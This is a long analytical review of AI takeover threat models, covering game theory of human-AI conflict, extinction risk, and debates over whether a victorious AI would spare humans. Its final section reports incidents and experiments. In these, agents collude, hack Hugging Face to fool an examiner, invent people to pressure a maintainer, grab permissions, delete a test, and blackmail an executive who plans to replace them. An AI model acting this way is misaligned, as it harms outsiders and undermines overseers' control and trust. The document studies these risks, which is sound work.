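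Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it would be for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI could gain it quickly, any war would be over before a race for resources began. AIs might also avoid war by making agreements and checking that everyone kept them, although human governments have often failed to do this when they could have.

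Rivalry among AIs could sometimes help people. An AI would have a reason to protect its human allies, although its rivals would have a reason to attack them. The danger of humans building another AI would also matter less to an AI if several already existed.

### A game in which each side does best by attacking

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, use game theory to explain why AIs and humans might attack each other. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that discusses their model, says there is almost no other formal work on conflict between humans and AGIs.

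*AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from the fact that AI systems are property. A company may delete or retrain its system at any time, and has good reason to if the system's goals aren't quite right. A system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less than a replacement with 80% overlap. If the system resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company. An AI that wanted only to escape its owner would therefore have to deal with everyone who might help the owner. The company benefits from replacing the system, but the risk that it fights back is shared by people who have never heard of it.

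In the game, each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include switching an AI off or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers try to disempower the other side permanently, because an opponent who recovered could strike back. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
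|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. If humans keep the peace, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Humans face the same payoffs, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by keeping the peace.

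The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order follows from the assumptions that an attacker can seize resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. The result also requires a surprise attack to be worth more than peace. If a surprise attack were worth 2,900 instead of 5,000, an AI that expected humans to leave it alone would do better to leave them alone too.

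Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game to escape, and they accept that other games might describe the situation. Their table shows how two sides that don't hate each other could end up in a war that both would rather avoid. The table is weaker evidence that this would happen, because nobody knows what a surprise attack would be worth.

### Letting AIs trade and own property

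Threatening to punish an AI wouldn't help if it already expected its owner to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only under certain payoffs. Salib and Goldstein imagine that humans respect this right but still make the AIs work mostly for them, which gives the AIs a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs would obey because fighting would get them only 1,000, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, which would get them 3,000.

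If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to share with the AIs, too little to leave the AIs more than 1,000 and themselves more than 3,000. Humans would also have to give something up every day to honor the right, so AIs might doubt that it would last. Humans who expected AIs to keep getting stronger would have another reason to attack while they could still win.

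Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals, and sue if the buyer didn't provide it.

In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. Peace is then the best outcome for both, provided each expects the other to keep it. If either side expects an attack, it should still attack first, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein think humans could make peace more likely by granting the rights early, while they could still force AIs to work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would show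 that they meant to cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of countries also link trade to less conflict, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, both sides were human and could expect to keep needing each other.

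### Objections to the remedy

The calculation of 1,667 trades leaves out the chance that trade will end. If that chance is *q* after each trade, the expected value of all the trades is 3/*q*, which is more than 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, the chance of trade ending within a year would have to be below about 20%. Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to later gains would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if *q* is above 0.06%, no number of trades is enough. More frequent or more valuable trades would make the condition easier to meet.

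Only future trades give an AI a reason not to attack, because it could keep what it had earned from past ones. An AI that expected robots to replace its last human workers next year would lose little by attacking, so the protection would be weakest just before people stopped being useful. Salib and Goldstein agree that their remedy fails if human labour loses its value to AIs, or if the AIs' main shortage is energy, since people need energy to live.

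Owning property could also make an AI more dangerous, because the AI could buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid it to buy weapons or influence, or to improve itself without human oversight, and they would give it no right to copy itself. They argue that the rights would make war less likely, because in their model war is almost certain without them. At worst, the rights would only delay war, though the AI might be stronger by then. That argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right model of relations between humans and AIs. If humans and AIs could have kept the peace anyway, giving AIs the means to grow stronger might add to the danger.

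Some people also worry that humans couldn't take back rights they had given to AIs. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would readily override those rights after a frightening attack. This may reassure humans, but AIs could foresee it too, and they would have less reason to trust humans who would cancel their rights because another AI misbehaved.

The model also treats all AIs as one player and all humans as another, so it leaves out wars between AIs. In such a war, an AI that honoured its contracts with people might lose to one that didn't.

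Salib and Goldstein don't claim that rights would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses. They explain why with an example. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect 98% from fighting and would accept peace only if humans kept no more than about 2%. Humans could live very well on 2% of a much larger economy, but they would need some way to make the AI keep to the agreement.

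### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Even an AI that wanted to remove humans as rivals might find it hard to kill all of them. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) describes a study he led at RAND, an American research organisation. The study examined whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

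The researchers found that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI controlled every warhead. They couldn't rule out extinction through disease or a deliberately altered climate, though either would be extremely difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer notes that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

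The researchers concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems it needed
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without human support, since it would have to continue after society collapsed

Vermeer says that none of the extinction scenarios his team studied could happen by accident. This is somewhat reassuring about nuclear war, disease and ordinary climate change, but the team didn't study an automated industry that keeps doubling in size until Earth is too hot to live on.

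The study also sets its bar at human extinction, which is more than an AI worried about rivals would need to achieve. A few thousand survivors without electricity couldn't build a superintelligence, and their descendants would need generations to rebuild the chip industry. An AI that attacked people only for fear of a competitor would have little reason to hunt down the last of them, even if it had already killed billions.

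## The view that humans would be spared because sparing them is cheap

An AI that had taken all the power on Earth might no longer fear people, but it would still have to decide whether to let them live while its industry grew. Greenblatt accepts that a completely indifferent AI would let them die. But he and Christiano think keeping people alive would take so few resources that an AI with even a very slight concern for them might do it.

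### What a delay would cost

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, nearly all of it from building faster. Building as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year".

A delay reduces the resources available because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of everything reachable. A month's delay would therefore lose a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 60 billion.

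In the comments on his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then carry on. If output grew in proportion to power use, it would be about 256 times today's by the time solar panels reached the first farmland. A month's output would then be worth about $300,000 per person, which could plausibly pay for a shelter with its own food supply. Moving people in might be harder, since housing eight billion people within a month would mean moving about 280 million a day. But even a year's delay would lose the AI only a fifth of a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

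Greenblatt ranks three ways of keeping people alive by cost. The table converts his estimates into galaxies at Ord's rate.

| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's estimate | Galaxies lost | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth in livable condition | Probably under a year's delay, and under three years at most | Up to 3, or 9 at most | Up to 0.2 billionths, or 0.6 at most |
| People in shelters | Probably under a month's delay | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.017 billionths |
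| Digital copies of people | About a trillionth of all resources | 0.015 | 0.001 billionths |

A delay of less than two days would put about a trillionth of the reachable universe beyond an AI's reach. Greenblatt later wrote that scanning everyone's brain might delay an AI about as long as building shelters, so keeping people as digital copies may not save much time. Upkeep adds almost nothing in either case, since giving humanity its own star forever would take less than one part in 10²⁰ of what the AI could eventually reach.

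These figures assume a patient AI with no competitors. If alien civilisations are spreading towards us, they could claim territory during the delay, and Matolcsi estimates that the AI could then lose up to one part in 100 million of the resources within its reach for each year it waits, 50 times Ord's figure. An impatient AI could lose much more. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of the value, roughly 50 million times as much as a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans. An AI racing against other AIs could also lose too much by waiting a month.

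### The price of leaving Earth some sunlight

Yudkowsky agrees that sparing Earth would take very little of an AI's resources, but denies that an AI would spare it for that reason. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who won't give away $77 of his $170 billion just because he can afford to. That is the same fraction of his wealth as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

Some readers took this to mean that Arnault never gives anything away. In a follow-up to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explained that his claim was narrower. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion, far fewer than the number of possible purchases. People couldn't easily sell him something for $77 either. He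 would buy an Oreo at that price only if he wanted one that badly and had no cheaper way to get it.

The $77 covers only the sunlight that strikes Earth. A gap in a Dyson swarm would have to let through much more, because the Sun is a wide disc and most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth. Drescher describes two designs. In one, the collectors would carry engines and move aside whenever they came between Earth and the Sun. In the other, the swarm would have a permanent empty band in the plane of Earth's orbit, so that passive collectors never blocked Earth's sunlight.

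Drescher estimates that the band would take up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the swarm's area, but her calculation treats the Sun as a point. For the whole Sun to shine on the whole Earth, the band would have to be about 850,000 kilometres wide at Mercury's distance. A narrow band around the middle of a sphere takes up a share of the sphere's area equal to half the band's width divided by the sphere's radius, which here is 425,000 ÷ 57.9 million, or about 0.7%.

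| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's light | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that strikes Earth | 4.5 ten-billionths | $77 |
| A gap that follows Earth | 14 millionths | About $2 million |
| A permanent band, if the Sun were a point | 4 parts in 100,000 | About $7 million |
| A permanent band, with the Sun's true width | 0.7% | About $1.2 billion |

A second ring of collectors outside Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that missed Earth. This would bring the loss back towards $77, but the ring would need roughly a tenth as much area as the main swarm.

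Even the permanent band would barely delay an AI planning to settle other galaxies. Losing 0.7% of the Sun's light would add less than three minutes to the six hours that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for powering the launches. The $77 figure is too low for most designs, but even with a corrected figure, sparing Earth would take few resources on the scale that matters to Greenblatt.

His case is also consistent with the Arnault comparison as Yudkowsky explains it. Both think that even if sparing people takes few resources, an AI will do it only if it wants to. They disagree about how likely an AI is to want that, and about how much a slight wish would achieve.

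### Slight concern and slight spending

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. Unless she likes variety, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples.

An AI with linear goals, for which twice the resources are always worth twice as much, would choose in the same way. It would value its ten-billionth galaxy as much as its first, so having plenty would not make it more generous. By Ord's figures, an AI that delayed for a month would lose about 25 billion stars, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy, or about three stars for each living person. A patient AI with linear goals would accept the delay only if it valued each life more than whatever it could do with three stars.

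Another reader, commenting on the Redwood Research version of the notes, imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to spare them. The reader thought such an AI might slow its expansion to keep people alive. But at Ord's rate, a delay of only 14 minutes would lose it eight million stars.

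The result is very different if each doubling of an AI's resources is worth the same to it, however much it already has. Such an AI would lose only about 24 trillionths of the value of one doubling by waiting a month, so it would keep people alive even if it valued their survival only slightly more than that.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to devote a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how vast those resources are. He would call the apple buyer's attitude a slight preference, which he accepts wouldn't save anyone. He also accepts that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour the people using some of it. But he doesn't think advanced minds must be like that. He argues that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

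Christiano also draws on human behaviour. People spend far more than a trillionth of the world's yearly output, which is about $120, on protecting the environment, honouring gods that others doubt exist and treating fictional characters well. This shows that some minds spend a small share of their resources on things they care about only a little. But humanity spends money on almost everything partly because it contains billions of people with different interests. A single AI with one set of goals might be much more like the person who buys only peaches. Several AIs with different goals might be more like humanity, if those that cared about people could trade with the others or persuade them.

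Critics in the comments doubted that a superintelligence would inherit the human habit of caring about shares and ignoring absolute amounts. One thought the habit would make an advanced mind much less capable. That seems too strong, because an AI could pursue almost all its projects efficiently while setting aside a billionth of its resources for something else. A better objection is that training might never produce such a habit.

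An AI willing to spend a small share of its resources on humans might still fail to protect them if too many other causes competed for similar shares. If it wanted to give a billionth of its resources to each of a billion causes, it would have nothing left for its main goals, so it would have to drop some of the causes. It might also never get round to helping, because the share is so small. Someone who earns $50,000 a year won't organise her life around spending a billionth of it, which is a two-hundredth of a cent. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might handle such small tasks better than people do, but he counts possible neglect against his own view.

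### Concern acquired in training

The simplest reason an AI might care about people is that training left it with some concern for them. Christiano thinks this could happen in many ways, because he expects preferences to form in a messy way. He could imagine becoming 50% confident that an AI wouldn't care about people at all, but not 90% confident.

One of Soares's readers suggested that training on human culture might produce respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if none existed, but it would avoid harming those who did. Because this respect doesn't depend on liking humans, the AI would treat intelligent octopuses the same way. But respecting other species could require the AI to give up more resources. If it also respected whales and chimpanzees, sheltering people wouldn't be enough, and it might have to leave most of Earth alone.

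A critic of Greenblatt's notes argued that respect for existing beings is a very narrow target, and that if developers could hit it, they would have solved most of the problem of giving AI the right goals. Greenblatt replied that humans have some of this respect, although it is a narrow target for them too. The critic answered that Greenblatt was generalising from one example.

The exchange is partly about how much an AI would care about humans. Developers could instill slight care by accident even if they were unable to instill strong care on purpose. But humans came to care about one another while living in groups whose members needed each other, and an AI's training may not closely resemble those conditions. It also matters whether slight care would last, because Soares's doubts about instilling it are about an AI that has become very capable and has reflected on its goals.

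### Payment from someone else

An AI that did not care about people at all might still keep them alive because someone else would give it something in return. Greenblatt guesses that this possibility accounts for about 60% of his hope that humans would be spared, and the chance that the AI itself would care about them accounts for the other 40%.

Humans whom the AI had defeated would be in a poor position to make such a deal. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to honour an agreement with humans, because they couldn't punish it for breaking its word. Anything the AI received in return would have to come from someone with more to offer.

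The buyers might be aliens whom the AI expected to meet. Even a few who wanted humans alive could be enough, if they could offer the AI more than the little it would give up by sparing them. But some buyers might prefer a frozen copy of humanity, unchanged by millions of years of further history, and others might want people for a zoo. One critic argued that the AI would therefore do better to store people, because it could sell the copies to almost anyone and rebuild the solar system later if a buyer asked. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider as bad as death.

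Matolcsi proposes that other humans could reward an AI for sparing us. Suppose that somewhere a civilisation like ours builds an AI that shares its goals, and spreads across much of the universe. It could run many simulations of societies about to build their first superintelligence, realistic enough to fool a young AI. If a misaligned AI took over one of these simulated worlds, spared the humans and permanently altered itself so that it would never harm them, the civilisation would give it ten planets in the real universe. If the AI harmed them, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before altering itself, it could expect at most a computer to run on.

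An AI in the real world couldn't be sure that it wasn't being tested. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to being in such a simulation. Sparing people gains it ten planets with probability *p* and loses it one planet, Earth, with probability 1 − *p*. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare them if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. This argument works for an AI with linear goals and no concern for humans. If sparing people also delayed the AI's expansion, ten planets would be far too few, and Matolcsi would raise the offer until it exceeded the loss. He thinks a successful civilisation could make that offer with less than a ten-millionth of its resources.

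In such exchanges, known as acausal trade, parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Soares doubts that the humans who succeeded would have enough to offer. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches that are all real. If our world needed 75 lucky coin flips to avoid disaster, the surviving branches would have only one part in 2⁷⁵, or about 38 billion trillion, of the combined weight of all branches. By Ord's figures, there are about 1.5 billion trillion reachable stars. If the survivors gave away all of them, their offer would be worth about a twenty-fifth of a star to an AI in the branches that failed.

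Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that the odds can't be that bad if anyone's work on AI safety is worth doing. Small chance events decades ago determined which researchers were born, and if one researcher can change the odds by even one part in ten billion, those events changed the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that going back 50 years would probably be enough to find branches that survive. But he said their inhabitants would be more distant from us, would have many other doomed populations to rescue and might not know which of those populations had really existed.

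While the two were later discussing terms for a bet on the question, Soares withdrew part of his argument. He accepted that an AI should be willing to take the offer if the simulations were convincing enough, and that the share of aliens who would give something in return because of such an agreement wasn't vanishingly small. He still thinks the arrangement amounts to selling humans to aliens. What happened next would depend mostly on what the aliens wanted, and he expects oblivion or, failing that, something very strange.

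Other readers doubted that the survivors would keep Matolcsi's commitment. One compared it to a child's promise to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on comic books. Another reader pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, and could reward young AIs for ignoring humans. This reader therefore thought simulations would add nothing to ordinary bargaining, in which a side with a small chance of winning can expect a similarly small share. Greenblatt thinks a share of one part in 100 million would be enough, so humans' chance of winning could be very small.

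Matolcsi lists several weaknesses in his argument. An AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward, or might think of too many possible simulators to know which to please. It might also want things that no decent civilisation would provide. And a reward of ten planets wouldn't stop it from using nuclear weapons if doing so improved its chance of winning the whole universe. He claims only that his argument makes it unreasonable to be more than 80% sure that AI would kill literally everyone. That limited claim seems fair, because the argument depends on how an unfamiliar mind would reason about parties it can't observe, which nobody can test yet.

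### Concern that people would hate

If an AI's very slight interest in humans could determine what happens to them, the form of that interest would matter greatly. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing us. He compares the AI to people who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change so much that the result was no longer nature.

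A substitute for humans that needs fewer resources might satisfy the AI, as a plush toy can satisfy a child who wants a pet. One reader expected crude simulated humans who praised the AI's work all day. Another pointed out that if tiny motives matter, so does a tiny wish to make Earth more beautiful or more law-abiding, and acting on that wish might kill everyone.

Greenblatt replies that the AI could do almost anything to Earth and still keep people alive, because shelters would take so few of its resources. He also expects that an AI that thought about its goals would settle on something less specific than rearranging the people who happened to be alive. But shelters wouldn't protect people from an AI that wanted to change them, and an AI that cared about people would have more reason to interfere with them than an indifferent one. Greenblatt acknowledges that someone might use humans to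 make threats, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

Some people would choose to live as a digital copy, but others would be horrified by it. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agrees or would accept it after reflection. An AI might therefore believe it had saved everyone when many of them would have said it had killed them. People whose copies were never run would be dead by any standard, but Greenblatt expects an AI with any reason to run the copies to do so, because it would take so few resources.

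### Greenblatt's estimates

Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also assumes that a takeover has happened, and he estimates the danger from each cause separately.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
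| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | – | 5% | About 25% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | – |
| All causes | – | About 25% | About 50% |

If the three extinction risks are independent, they add up to 22.5%, so the total of 25% is rounded up a little. The fact that sparing people would take few resources matters mainly for the first row. Caring very slightly about people wouldn't stop an AI from killing them to secure its victory, and Greenblatt expects about a quarter of humanity to die this way even if industry doesn't kill everyone.

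His estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills many people starts with two guesses. He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from its own concern or from trade. He first puts the chance that such a motive would be enough at 80%, then raises it to 85% because some AIs might care much more than slightly. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of many deaths. He lowers this to 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

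The next table uses different values for the two guesses and keeps the rest of his method, including the final reduction of about a tenth. The 15% is the top of the range given by the reader who proposed the points for stars and lives.

| Chance of a slight motive | Chance that it is enough | Chance that industry kills many people |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 25% |
| 85% | 50% | 52% |
| 15% | 85% | 79% |
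| 15% | 50% | 83% |

The second row shows how much the estimate depends on whether AIs that care about humans would set aside a share of their resources for them. Someone could agree with Greenblatt that AIs will probably care a little, doubt that this concern would survive linear goals, and arrive at twice his estimate. The third row is for people who doubt that AIs will care about humans or get anything in return for sparing them. If extinction still made up three fifths of the cases in which many people die, as in Greenblatt's figures, the chance that industry causes extinction would rise from 15% to about 47%.

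Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic in the comments on the notes. He put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive at 35%. If the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome, he thought it 75% likely that trade would provide enough incentive. He raised his estimate that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. If the 25% also refers to industrial growth alone, the chance of extinction from all causes is about 32%.

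He doesn't think people should act very differently depending on whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%. Even if everyone survived, humans would have lost control of their future, and he expects that future to be much worse.

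## What experiments and incidents show about present AI systems

Greenblatt's estimates depend on what an AI would want after a takeover. Nobody can observe that, but experiments and incidents show how present AI systems behave when a task gives them a reason to take something, use someone or get round someone who objects. Each of the four routes involves a different kind of behaviour, so evidence for one may have little bearing on another. For example, an agent that breaks into a company's servers to finish a job might have no interest in the servers once the job is done.

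### Harm to outsiders in pursuit of a task

Amodei, Olah and colleagues described the problem of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), when systems that might cause serious side effects were still hypothetical. Their example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If the designers reward the robot only for removing dirt, knocking over the vase does not reduce its reward. In July 2026, AI agents with assigned tasks acted against real companies and people.

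The larger incident began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached some of its private records. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

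METR examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 66 wanted logins or computer systems that the agents could share, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Most had several motives, and METR's list does not include harming Hugging Face. The counts are rough because AI agents sorted the motives and METR had no time to check their work in detail. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for its analysis.

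The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone had asked of them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its hacking tests had targeted people on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

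Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so these percentages could easily differ in another test. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

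The agents broke in and deceived people to get Hugging Face's data and the maintainer's approval, so these cases are closer to the baker's use of yeast than to the council's salting of the road. They also differ somewhat from the broken vase, which the robot had no use for. To avoid the harm, the agents would have had to get permission or go without.

### Whether agents take more than they need

An AI that breaks rules to finish a task may still stop once it has what the task needs. The Hugging Face incident contains evidence both for and against this.

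Within hours of their first messages, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned them a perfect score. They withheld these because they wrongly believed that an automated examiner would read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the examiner, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the examiner worked. Their behaviour resembles that of Bostrom's paperclip-maker, which keeps using resources to check how many paperclips it has made.

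One agent considered a further trick to improve its chances but decided against it. It was already more than 90% confident in its answer, and it estimated that the trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20%. Bostrom's AI can add cameras without endangering its paperclips, but real attempts to gain certainty or resources can backfire, so an agent with a limited goal may have good reason to stop.

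The agents also acquired access they had no immediate use for. By 13 July they had administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR doesn't know whether they used those rights. Some agents said that better general capabilities would help the whole group. This is a clear example of agents pursuing resources as an instrumental goal, though their aim was still to pass the test.

The agents pursued survival, another item on Bostrom's list, less consistently. Several volunteered for experiments that could crash their own systems and make them fail their tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Some had concluded that their own tasks were already lost, so they had less to lose by volunteering. Even so, an agent concerned only with its own score would have had little reason to help.

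In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested more systematically whether models take power they don't need. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave each a series of ten maintenance jobs, such as creating a user account with limited access. A model could do every job with the permissions it had, but more power would have been useful. While changing the login settings, for example, it might give itself permanent access to the system. Each model went through the series ten times under each of four conditions, making 2,800 jobs in total.

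An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The judge also scored each model on "resource acquisition", which covers hoarding, exploring networks and collecting unnecessary data.

| Model | Resource acquisition, before correction | All power-seeking, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
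| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The resource scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5 mini scored 3.7% for resource acquisition but only 0.8% for power-seeking of every kind, even before the correction, so the two scores can't both be simple counts of the same behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high total overstates the danger because the model often began the next job on the list before anyone had assigned it, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to confusion rather than strategy.

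Threatening to shut the model down if it failed too many jobs didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 1% of tasks with only this threat added, compared with 2% without it. But models misbehaved more when tasks took longer, at a rate of 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1% in tasks that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast behaved best partly because it gave up after four or five attempts, and it finished at most 43% of its jobs under any condition. GPT-5.2 finished up to 75%, but it sometimes cheated, and once deleted a test it couldn't pass.

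These results fit Yudkowsky's claim that training on hard problems teaches a system to look for ways around obstacles. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as highly persistent.

The low rates in this test are good evidence that the seven models don't routinely grab power during short maintenance jobs. But all seven are older than the models in the July incidents, and a ten-job series gives an agent little time to benefit from anything it accumulates. The judge might also miss subtle cases. It flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, but those would have been easy to spot.

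Researchers can also offer a model power and see whether the offer changes its behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) includes tests of this kind, offering influence over anywhere from less than 5% to 99.9% of an imaginary organisation. These tests bear more directly on whether extra power continues to appeal to a model, but influence over an imaginary organisation is very different from control of land or energy.

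### People who stand in the way

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known test of whether models will harm people who threaten them. In one scenario, a model that handles email for an invented company finds messages showing that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. In another, the executive is trapped in a server room and will die unless an alert reaches the emergency services, and the model can cancel the alert. The researchers deliberately left the models few ways to protect their goals without harming the executive.

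Many models blackmailed the executive, and several cancelled the alert. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. These results are relevant to the danger that an AI would remove people as threats, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would do so, because few real inboxes contain both an executive's plan to replace the AI and evidence of that executive's affair.

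In a longer version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the misbehaviour arose because Anthropic had trained its models to behave well mainly in conversation, not when acting on their own with software tools. When a model met an unfamiliar dilemma, it seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as a fictional AI would. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

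They then compared ways to fix the problem. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a person asks for advice about a difficult choice worked just as well and needed far less text.

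This is encouraging because those conversations looked nothing like the test, which suggests that developers can teach models something broader than not to blackmail executives. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on scenarios like the test's can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing after such training, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

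The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have achieved perfect scores on these tests. But when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The company explained that the model had often written that it was being tested, and had probably detected the tests in other cases without mentioning them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to predict what the model would do in a real emergency.

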